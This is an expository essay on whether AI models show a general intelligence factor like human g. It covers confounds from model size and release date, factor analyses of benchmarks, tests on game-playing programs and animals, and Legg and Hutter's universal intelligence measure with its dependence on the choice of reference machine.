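Most factor analyses of AI models pool older and newer models, so two unrelated abilities may correlate because newer models are better at both. The same thing happens if you test children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary and the long jump, since older children do better on both. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

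A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose two tests correlate at r, and a background variable such as age or size explains a share s of the variance in each, raising both. The correlation that remains after removing the background variable is

(r − s) / (1 − s)

If r is 0.64 and s is 0.30, the remaining correlation is 0.49. If s is also 0.64, nothing remains.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model lies above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in the five benchmarks. The first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, compared with 90% before the adjustment, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

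Zhu did the same with the 2026 models. Release date explained about half the variance of the leading factor in the three-factor solution, and that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so these data alone can't establish that release date makes any difference to the share. With one entry per model, the drop was 24 points.

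To test the effect of model size, Kearns fitted a curve predicting each of his 19 task scores from parameter count, which explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After he removed the predicted part, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about as the formula would suggest. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from roughly 62% of the variance across the 19 tasks to 49%. Size therefore inflates the general factor, but a large factor remains after its effect is removed.

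Adjusting for size or release date doesn't necessarily give a more correct answer. A newer model may really be more capable, just as fifteen-year-olds know more words than five-year-olds. Zhu makes this point about release dates, which stand in for better data, algorithms and training. Someone choosing between two models on the market wants the unadjusted factor. The adjusted one is more useful for testing whether models that beat others of their size or age in one area also beat them elsewhere.

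Hardy and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how model size affects the factors. They estimated how much the general factor and the six benchmark factors change when the parameter count goes up tenfold, controlling for who submitted the model and how they had tuned it. The general factor rose by 1.05 units, and the factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52. The other five changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Tuning models to follow instructions raised the instruction-following factor by 1.82 but lowered the factor for solving short mysteries and similar puzzles by 1.03.

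So model size may be a common cause of the scores, in which case part of the machine factor would reflect that cause as well as summarize the scores. But size is an odd candidate for g, because developers choose it in advance and anyone can read it in the specifications without testing the model.

### Does separating size from ability remove the factor?

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size. He first ran an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, with five factors. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and the next for 16%. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on the largest factor.

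Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model". In ordinary factor analysis, the abilities are numbers that the software estimates from the scores. In his version, model size influences each ability, and the abilities produce the scores, along with errors specific to each task. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and he concluded that the dominant factor was illusory.

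The trouble is that he had changed two things at once. As well as adding size, he transformed the scores to allow for the way accuracy levels off near the top and near the level of guessing. For a score p and a guessing rate c, the transformed score depends on

ln[(p − c) / (1 − p)]

On a four-option test, this gives about −0.13 for a score of 60%, 1.87 for 90% and 4.30 for 99%. The step from 90% to 99% therefore counts for more than the step from 60% to 90%.

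Kearns also analyzed the transformed scores without size, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size had hardly changed the split, so the dominant factor disappeared because of the new scale. The analysis therefore fails the description check, since it went from one dominant factor to two large ones even though the models' answers were the same. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the twelve benchmarks, the leading factor's share instead rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

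The split also doesn't rule out a general factor. Each of Kearns's three main factors rises with model size, so they very probably correlate, and an analyst could extract a general factor from them, as Johnson and colleagues did with human tests.

Kearns's prediction tests also suggest that the factor is more than a stand-in for model size, because size alone predicted scores much less accurately than the other two methods he tried. He hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the weaker models' scores on it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for ordinary principal components and 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, although the difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

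The structured capabilities model is still useful. It scored better than the ordinary version on measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, and its three abilities appear at different model sizes. One covers counting and simple parsing and improves in fairly small models. Another includes sarcasm and common-sense judgments about causes. The third, tracking changes over many steps, appears mainly in the largest models.

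### Shared data and training for the tests

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests that language models' scores could be positively correlated because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The models must also take in different amounts of a similar mixture, because models that had learned equally well from the same text would be alike, and factor analysis relies on differences. If the mixture always includes law, chemistry and computer code, a model that learns more of it will improve at all three, even if knowing law is no help with chemistry.

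The models are also often related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are retuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. In the extreme case, a leaderboard with a hundred exact copies of each of two models effectively has only two test-takers, so any two benchmarks on which those models differ will correlate at exactly 1 or −1. Real variants differ more than exact copies do, but a sample of 4,000 still contains much less information than 4,000 unrelated models would.

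Developers are another possible source, since they know which benchmarks people watch and can train their models to do well on them. Rich, populous countries win more Olympic medals in both rowing and judo, although rowing practice doesn't help anyone at judo. Similarly, a company with a large budget could pay for separate improvements in mathematics, coding and science, and its model would look generally able.

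Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's models became excellent at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also mentions that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if every skill came from one source. Epoch AI admits that neither observation is decisive. Specialised data could also improve unrelated skills.

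### Is the factor getting weaker?

The title of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* refers to a change over time. It divides the models into four periods and analyses each one separately, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

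The last period begins with models that reason at length before answering. Developers may have started to specialise then, and the general factor may have begun to break up.

Four models are far too few to show this. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance, or about 70% with three models. The figures for the first and last periods are therefore close to what random numbers would give. The paper calls the result unconfirmed, which partly acknowledges this problem.

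There are also more ordinary reasons for a fall. Models from a single period resemble each other more than models from six years, which lowers correlations. Spearman gave the same reason for the weak correlations other researchers had found among Columbia University students. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy, and when every model scores above 90%, small chance differences determine the ranking. When the paper adds models one by one without dividing them into periods, the first component always explains more than 90% of the variance and ends at 93.3%.

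The negative correlations that the paper takes as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one are also weaker evidence than they seem. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, the paper finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the component was almost a plain average, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. After that subtraction, the remainders have to add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks of equal variance, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25.

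The two benchmarks of harder reasoning, in mathematics and science, remained positively correlated (0.59), as did the benchmarks of school arithmetic and programming (0.53). These correlations could reflect real groups of skills, but they come from only 19 models.

Zhu's data are a better guide to whether the general factor has split into several, because they include many models from well after September 2024. Parallel analysis of those data still found a single factor. The two studies used different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared in detail, but if the general factor was splitting in 2024, it should have been harder to detect by July 2026.

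### What the factor predicts

A model's average score across benchmarks predicts its scores on similar benchmarks well. Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors together explained 81%. That small gain was statistically significant with linear methods, but with methods based on decision trees the average predicted better than the three factors. The eleven always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well the academic benchmarks alone would predict the economic ones.

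The first of the three factors explained only 11% on its own, probably because the software had rotated the factors, redistributing the shared variance so that each factor lined up with a few benchmarks. Rotating them this way spreads the general part across the factors, so the first factor listed isn't necessarily general.

Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They used results from weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks. Their predictions were better than those based on a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

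The general factor is much less reliable for identifying the best model. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor, after adjusting for each model's size, tuning and submitter. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the old one, but only one model from the old top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Results are also less predictable on tests that differ from the usual benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. One was Raven's matrices, a puzzle test. In another, the model had to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. The third was a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven ordinary benchmarks.

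But the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the low correlation may be due to chance. If it isn't, a test that is closely tied to g in people has almost nothing to do with the general factor in machines. One likely reason is that the models couldn't read the pictures properly, so the test may have measured their vision more than their reasoning. Their written reasoning sometimes mentioned shapes that weren't there. People had the opposite difficulty, getting 81% right with pictures but only about 44% when the same kind of puzzle used letters and symbols.

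Epoch AI suggests checking the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still rose with the general factor, that would be hard to explain by separate work on each skill. Such a benchmark is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for them, and the new benchmarks that attract attention tend to be ones the best models do badly on.

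## How to check whether the factor depends on human tasks

Even when no developer has trained for a benchmark, a person usually thought it worth writing, which raises a broader objection to using factor analysis on machines. A factor summarises scores on a battery of tests, and people chose those tests because the tests made sense to them and because people differed in how well they did. So a high score on the factor reflects ability on the kinds of task people choose, and cannot show ability on any others.

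It's hard to dispute that people choose the tests or that a factor summarises them. The conclusion goes further than this, because ability on the chosen tasks might happen to go with ability on the rest. Whether it does is something researchers can test, but they first need to separate four ways in which a battery can be human:

- People choose the tasks, such as vocabulary, school arithmetic or graduate-level science.
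- People set the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo describes a 1995 experiment by Fogarty and Stankov that gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group. The more able group then had the higher correlations, the reverse of the usual finding.
- People choose the format, such as the pictures in Raven's matrices, which language models may not have been able to read properly.
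- People are the reference population. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.47 among children of normal ability and 0.78 among children of low ability, so even a change from one group of humans to another affects the factor.

Giving human exams to machines changes only the population being tested. Converting the exams to a machine-readable format also changes how the tasks are presented, but the tasks and their difficulty still come from the human exams.

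### Adding four tasks of no human interest

The four tests used earlier to explain factor analysis had a first eigenvalue of 2.69. Suppose we add four tasks that no school would set, such as predicting the output of randomly chosen short programs. The new tasks correlate at 0.81 with each other and at zero with the human tests.

The correlation table now consists of two separate blocks, and its eigenvalues are those of the blocks. When n tests all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, so for the new tasks it is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43. This is larger than the human tests' 2.69, so the first principal component of the whole battery comes from the new tasks. It explains 43% of the variance and gives every human test a weight of zero. A test-taker who came top in all four human tests but was average on the new tasks would get an average score on this component.

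Which block comes first depends on how many tests of each kind there are. If the new tasks correlated at only 0.5, their eigenvalue would be 2.5 and the human tests would supply the first component. Adding two more tasks of the same kind would raise it to 3.5 and put the human tests second again. Someone can therefore make a particular ability look like the main one by writing more tests of it.

A careful analyst would keep both components, since both eigenvalues are above 1, and would not call either general. The example therefore proves that no factor is independent of its battery. Real abilities may not split this way, because the zero correlations between the blocks were assumed. If every new task instead correlated at 0.3 with every human test, the first component would have positive weights on all eight and explain about 54% of the variance.

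An experimenter could give the same systems a battery of human tasks and a set of tasks that nobody selected for human interest. They could then use the correlation between the two sets to check whether the general factor from one predicts scores on the other.

### Game-playing programs and random programs

Hernández-Orallo looked for a general factor among artificial agents, first in the 2015 General Video Game AI competition. The 23 entries were programs that played 49 games new to them. Each game had five levels, and each program tried every level five times. Counting each level as a task gives 245 tasks.

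The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and only 58% of the pairs correlated positively. A single factor explained 22% of the variance in the game scores. In the factor analyses of language models, the average correlation was between 0.56 and about 0.88.

The true correlation may be somewhat higher. On some levels every program failed, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to all the results to make the correlations computable. After standardising, the scores on those levels are just noise, which pulls the average correlation towards zero.

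The games were also human inventions, such as "pacman", "zelda" and "sokoban", so the weak factor can't be due to tasks that humans find meaningless. It more likely comes from the algorithms tested, since different ones did best on different games. Human tasks don't guarantee a general factor if the programs tested on them are specialised enough.

The same data provide a check on human-set difficulty. The games' levels differ in layout, resources and the behaviour of other characters, and Hernández-Orallo first used the level number as a measure of difficulty. It correlated at −0.03 with the programs' average performance, so he had to estimate difficulty from the programs' failures instead. This made the measure depend on which programs were tested.

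His second experiment removed more of the human choices. Each task took place on a ring of 21 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gave each cell a new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and he used all of them, so he didn't have to pick the interesting ones. He tested 400 randomly generated programs of up to 20 instructions, which could move around the ring and change the cell they were on. They earned rewards for having 1s nearby.

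The correlations averaged 0.125, and 91% were positive. A program that writes 1s wherever it goes will do well under most rules, which explains this apparent weak positive manifold. Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the reward in half of the tasks, so that the programs needed 0s nearby, and let them detect whether their last reward had been good. The average correlation fell to 0.004, and the variance explained by one factor from 16% to 1%.

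A shared scoring rule can therefore produce a positive manifold without any general ability. Language benchmarks may have a milder version of this problem. Nearly all of them reward a model for following instructions and giving its answer in the expected form, so a model that is bad at this will lose marks in both law and chemistry.

The random programs had no loops and most of them performed poorly, so there was little ability of any kind for a factor to measure. Their results therefore don't show that tasks without human interest have no general factor. A more informative experiment would give such tasks to capable systems that differ from each other, which none of the factor analyses of language models described earlier did.

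### Measuring generality one system at a time

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the reference population by examining how a single system's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. They compare two imaginary agents that both average 62.5%. One gets some marks on every task but always fails problems from one domain, however easy they are. The other reliably solves easy problems and fails more often as they get harder. They consider the second agent more general because its failures depend mainly on difficulty. A measure based only on how much the marks vary from task to task would rank the first as more general.

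Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh

Its spread is

S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

and its generality is 1/S. The integral in the formula for S is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, the two terms under the root cancel, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite.

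The paper also defines a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when success doesn't depend on difficulty. If q is the greatest difficulty, it is the square root of 1 − S² / [Ψ(q − Ψ)], or minus the root of the absolute value when that quantity is negative. Here are four systems with the same capability of 5 on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Tasks solved | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
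|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| All at 0, falling steadily to none at 10 | 2.89 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| None up to 5, all above | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

Measuring each person's generality can show differences between individuals that a general factor does not. When 496 people each attempted 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Average normalised generality was also low, at 0.31, and about 13% of the people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. But some individuals were very general, which the factor analysis could not have shown.

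In a second test, people and programs had to complete series of letters. The difficulty of each series came from Levin's Kt, a formula that combines the length and running time of a program that generates the series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the humans, because they solved some difficult series and failed simple ones with a different kind of pattern. But the measure doesn't always favour humans, since learning programs were more general than people of similar capability on a benchmark of simple interactive environments.

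The weak point of this check is that its results can change with the choice of difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two measures of difficulty. The first was the number of a flower's closest matches that belonged to other species, and the second was the number of yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needed to classify it. A neural network had the highest capability on the first measure, and a linear discriminant had the highest on the second. The most general program also differed between the two measures.

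Even stretching a single scale can reverse a ranking. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an earlier set of notes on the measure, acknowledges that a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve. Suppose difficulty h runs from 0 to 15. One system solves everything up to 5, so its capability is 5. Another solves 40% at every level, so its capability is 6. If we replace h with log₂(1 + h), the first system's capability becomes 2.6 and the second's 1.6. The measure passes the population check here but fails the description check, unless there is a good reason to prefer one scale.

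It doesn't always pass the population check either. When no independent measure of difficulty is available, the paper derives one from the test-takers' results. For the video-game programs, this gives an average normalised generality of 0.78. That isn't evidence that the programs were general, although it seems to contradict the weak factor in the same competition. The method turns each game into a series of thresholds based on rank, and a program that passes a high threshold automatically passes the lower ones. A program whose rank was completely random from game to game would score 0.82, because its curve would fall steadily from all to none, as in the second row of the table.

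### Mice, birds and other primates

A different kind of check is to test animals. If they show a general factor on tasks designed for them, schooling and language can't be the factor's only source.

The best-known work is on mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes a study of 56 mice on five learning tasks: fear conditioning, avoiding a place linked with something unpleasant, keeping track of their own position, telling odours apart, and finding their way. The tasks made different sensory and motor demands. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and one factor explained 38% of the variance. The researchers chose a genetically varied strain because nearly identical mice would have shown little variation to correlate.

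In a later experiment, *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance*, the first factor explained 41% to 42% of the variance in two groups of 30 mice. The paper calls this very similar to the 38% to 50% typical of human test batteries. But the mice did only five tasks, and a short battery makes the factor look stronger. With five tasks, 41% to 42% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.27. Twenty tasks with the same correlations would give about 31%.

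*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives 30% of the variance as the usual threshold for a general factor. This is too low for small studies, because testing a few dozen animals on five unrelated tasks would typically produce around 30% by chance.

An even shorter battery can make a factor look stronger than the human one. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports results from three tests given to 38 pied babblers, a southern African bird. The first component explained 59.5% of the variance, but the correlations between the tests were 0.65, 0.29 and 0.14, and only the largest was statistically significant. That correlation was between two closely related tasks, learning which of two options was rewarded and learning that the options had been switched.

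*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that most bird species tested so far have given results similar to those of mice and humans. Song sparrows are an exception, because their results showed two factors and some tasks did not load on the first. The paper suggests that unreliable scores may be the cause, which is possible, but it would be too convenient to explain every failure this way.

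A meta-analysis found a general factor across several primate genera, but *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, points out that correlations between species could have spurious causes. It argues that researchers need to study differences within a species. Pooling old and new AI models could raise a similar problem.

Some of the dispute is about statistics. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn that compressing many scores into a few components can mislead when researchers apply it incorrectly. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the relations between the original traits directly. In their example, the models revealed genetic associations that would otherwise have been missed.

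A factor found in two species may not be the same thing in both. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that animals rely more on learned associations in these tests, while humans are more likely to work out rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, a study of dogs, describes its common factor as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it.

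Animal research therefore weakens the claim that general factors come only from human exams, but people still designed the tasks, and many of those tasks measure learning. A timid animal might also be slow at any task that requires exploring unfamiliar equipment, just as a program that wrote 0s did badly across Hernández-Orallo's artificial worlds.

### Can intelligences be ranked on one line?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* against a single scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them up or weight them. One model might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

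They also see no principled reason to make humans the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so a test built around such tasks would make humans look narrow.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. For example, a program can misclassify an image after changes that are invisible to humans. One explanation is that the program uses real features of the image that people can't see. They argue that such a mistake doesn't show that the program lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

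Their point about weights is right, and systems A and B in the opening example are a simple case of it. They also argue that a single scale would lose a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. The strength of those correlations is an empirical question, and the paper is less convincing on it. It relies partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but in the study of separated twins, every test correlated positively with every other. Among language models, a single component often captures more than half the variance in benchmark scores, so one number loses less information than they suggest, at least on tasks resembling those benchmarks. It could lose much more on a wider range of tasks.

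The lack of correct weights matters to a comparison only when each system is better than the other at something, as with A and B.

Stuart Armstrong doubts that even human intelligence is general. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he argues that people can solve many kinds of problems, but only when the problems come in formats that suit human learning. People would be hopeless at predicting the behavior of a complicated Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) picked at random. He calls g a misnomer because it describes a correlation between human abilities and doesn't show that humans are good at everything.

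A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. This is a good objection to Armstrong's example, since a task that all such systems fail can't show that humans are especially narrow. The commenter added that humans can specialise in hundreds of fields they didn't evolve for, including chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong accepted that human intelligence is extremely successful, but suggested that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot. A fairer version of his test would use programs simple enough to predict and compare people with other systems that have similar resources.

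Armstrong also gives a reason why machine abilities might not rise together. Suppose a system's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, and that systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. The products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so developers get the most power for their effort by building the specialist. The numbers are invented, but whatever makes human abilities correlate need not apply to systems whose mix of abilities developers can choose.

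### What human tasks are still good for

The simplest defence of human tests is that they cover the tasks people care about, and François Chollet defends a human scope for tests of machines too. This defence works well for someone choosing a system to do office work, who would have little reason to rely on a test of predicting random programs. But it replaces a claim about general intelligence with one about usefulness for human purposes. It also makes the standard less stable, because what impresses people changes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of chess, which people regarded as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it.

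Agreement between different test batteries is good evidence that g doesn't depend on one publisher's questions, but it doesn't show that g is independent of how humans choose tasks. The three batteries in the twin study gave almost the same general factor, and Hernández-Orallo notes that g has appeared repeatedly in different populations and sets of tests. But in the eight-task example, psychologists could write many batteries resembling the four human tests. Their general factors would agree almost perfectly, and all of them would correlate at zero with the four new tasks. Spearman's indifference of the indicator doesn't solve this, because it applies only to tests that measure g. Agreement would answer the objection only if some of the batteries selected tasks in a different way, such as generating them by a fixed rule, which is the idea behind universal tests.

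The best defence is to admit that the measure is relative to humans and make it reproducible. Sound-level meters often weight frequencies according to how well people hear them. Two such meters can agree closely about how noisy a street is, although their readings would be a poor guide to what a bat hears. An intelligence test could be reproducible in the same way if its developers published and fixed the tasks, the weights and the human sample used to set the scale. A machine's score would then not depend on which other machines took the test.

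The measure's name would then need to match what it measures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest "familiar intelligence" for the degree to which something thinks like us, a term that "wears its anthropocentrism on its sleeve". They add that someone has to decide who "us" is. University students in a rich country and hunter-gatherers would find different abilities familiar, so scores based on the two groups could rank the same machines differently.

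## Replacing human tests with all computable tasks

Some computer scientists have tried to avoid choosing tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed scoring a system on every task that a computer could set. Nobody has to decide whether law or digit prediction belongs in the battery, because it includes every computable task. They still had to decide how much each task counts, and they wanted to settle that mathematically.

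### From a verbal definition to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then made each part of this definition precise.

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, sending the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each turn. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80%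 of the time, guessing one wins 32% of the time and guessing two wins 64%, so an agent that notices the bias can double its winnings by switching its guess.

The reward takes the place of instructions. An examiner can't explain the goal to a dog or an arbitrary program, but can reward it for doing the right thing.

Which agent earns the higher total reward can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per turn from then on. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a cut-off, so they allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early success counts relative to later success. For example, an environment that gives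 a reward of 1/2 for a right answer on the first turn, 1/4 on the second and so on will favour fast learners.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long record of coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

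If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all the allowed environments.

The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms, but then 58. Because simple environments carry most of the weight, agents that expect simple patterns do well. One of Legg and Hutter's reasons for accepting this is that intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which is an odd argument for a measure meant to be independent of human tests.

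The formula ranks some agents as most people would. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it is useless in nearly every environment except chess. A crude program that records which action brought a reward after each observation should beat it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

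Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall in this ranking. Much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, so they suggest people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

### The reference machine

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as objective and "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so computation isn't specific to any culture or species.

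The measure passes the population check, since an agent's score doesn't depend on which other agents exist, and it doesn't need a judge. The description check is harder to pass, because the length of a program depends on the language it's written in. The formula assumes a particular universal computer, the reference machine, whose programs determine how simple each environment is. All universal computers can run the same environments, but an environment that takes a 2-bit program on one may take a 5-bit program on another.

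Here are two agents and three environments, with complexities from two reference machines:

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A scores 0.225 + 0.050 + 0.003 = 0.278, and B scores 0.125 + 0.100 + 0.028 = 0.253. On machine 2 the first and last weights swap, so A scores 0.103 and B scores 0.341. The ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

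The usual defence is the invariance theorem. The complexities that any two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most about c bits, where c is a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This is reassuring for very long strings, since 100 bits hardly matter out of a million.

The invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same, because the formula weights each task by 2^(−K), and a difference of c bits in K can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c. In the example c is 3, so each weight can change by a factor of 8. A's score could then fall by a factor of 8 while B's rises by a factor of 8. A would be certain to stay ahead only if it had scored more than 64 times as much as B, but it scored 1.1 times as much. With a 100-bit translation program, A would need to have scored about 10^60 times as much.

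One can even build a reference machine that favours a chosen agent. If two deterministic agents, A and B, act differently in some situation they can both reach, then some environment leads them both there and gives B a reward of 1 and A nothing. A new reference machine can run this environment when given the one-digit program "1", and treat any program beginning with "0" as the old machine would treat the rest of that program. The new machine is still universal, but this environment now has a weight of 1/2 and every other environment has half its old weight. B therefore scores at least 0.5 and A scores less than 0.5. The same construction could favour A by using an environment that rewards A.

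Jan Leike and Hutter himself also concluded, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective. They showed that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave badly. If the machine gives enough weight to environments where any departure from a fixed routine brings zero reward forever, AIXI sticks to the routine. It never learns that the danger isn't real, because it would have to depart from the routine to find out.

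One can reasonably reply that such machines are contrived, since a machine with a whole environment built into it isn't simple. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, and they suggested allowing only simple reference machines, for example those with few internal states and symbols. They expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly capable agents. But someone has to choose how to measure a machine's simplicity, and counting states and symbols is only one way. Legg and Hutter mention a 2006 attempt by Müller to identify the simplest universal machines, but say nobody had found an elegant solution.

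In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that it is a mistake to treat an agent as software separate from the hardware that interprets it. He instead models the agent as part of its environment. He also replaces simplicity with "weakness", where a weaker hypothesis is compatible with more possibilities. His earlier paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), reports experiments in binary arithmetic in which the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest.

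Bennett's approach avoids measuring program length, but his proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely. What counts as one task depends on how someone divides up the possible states of the world, which is the same difficulty that arose with the die.

### A test that can stop at any time

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest for a given task, you would need to know what every shorter program eventually does. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

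Legg and Hutter defend their formula as a definition, which a practical test could approximate. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Statisticians can check for many regularities, though not for all of them. If the definition covered only the regularities on a particular list, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that met it. This is a good reason to separate the definition from the test, but it doesn't help with the reference machine, because there the definition itself is in doubt.

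Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that an examiner could run as a test. They first objected that sampling environments with the original weights would produce the same trivial ones again and again. By their rough estimate, about 16 environments with complexities of 4 bits or less would have 95% of the weight.

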